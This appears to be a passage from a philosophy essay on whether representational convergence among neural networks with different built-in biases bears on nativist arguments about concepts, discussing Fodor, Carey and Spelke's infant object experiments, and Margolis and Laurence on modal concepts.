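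The fewer possibilities a learner starts with, the less information she needs from experience to find the right one. To single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses, she needs about 20 bits, enough to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A learner whose endowment has narrowed the possibilities to four needs only 2 bits. Both learners could represent the right hypothesis from the start, so Fodor's argument applies equally to both, even though the first needs ten times as much information from experience.

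Some nativists about language think a child has only a few possible grammars to choose from. A network with random weights usually starts with many more possibilities. If networks with different biases arrive at the same one out of a vast number, much of the information that led them to it probably came from their data. Agreement between networks with the same bias wouldn't support this conclusion, because the bias might have ruled out most of the alternatives.

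### Which nativists have most to lose?

Convergence would most weaken the argument that a concept must be innate because everybody has it. If general-purpose learners with different endowments regularly acquired the same concept from ordinary data, a nativist could no longer use its universality alone as evidence that it was innate. She would need evidence that it appears early or requires little experience.

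Fodor's radical nativism is also vulnerable, but refuting it doesn't require convergence. It claims that no learner can learn a primitive concept, so a single network that learned one from data would be a counterexample. Fodor could still deny that the network had acquired a concept in the strict sense, because its representation did not have the right content or did not combine with others to form thoughts. If that reply is correct, agreement between any number of similar networks would not refute him either.

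More moderate nativists have less reason to worry. Carey and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke think that infants start with a few specialised systems, including one for objects. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed four-month-old babies a screen swinging backwards through 180 degrees until the babies were bored. The experimenters then placed a block behind the screen. In one version, the block stopped the screen. In the other, the experimenters secretly removed the block, so the screen seemed to pass through it. The babies looked longer at the second version, which suggests that they expected the hidden block to stay where it was.

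This argument depends on how young the babies were, so agreement between networks trained on millions of pictures doesn't challenge it. The argument would be harder to defend if networks without built-in knowledge of objects learned to predict the same thing from about four months of what a baby sees and feels. If networks with different architectures did so reliably, infants might not need a special system for objects either.

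Convergence also provides little evidence so far about where the most abstract concepts come from. Margolis and Laurence doubt that a learner with no prior ability to represent possibility could acquire concepts of what might have been or what must be. Researchers have mostly compared how networks represent colours, animals, everyday objects and facts about the actual world. Agreement on these doesn't show that a general-purpose learner could acquire the concept of possibility from experience of what actually happens.
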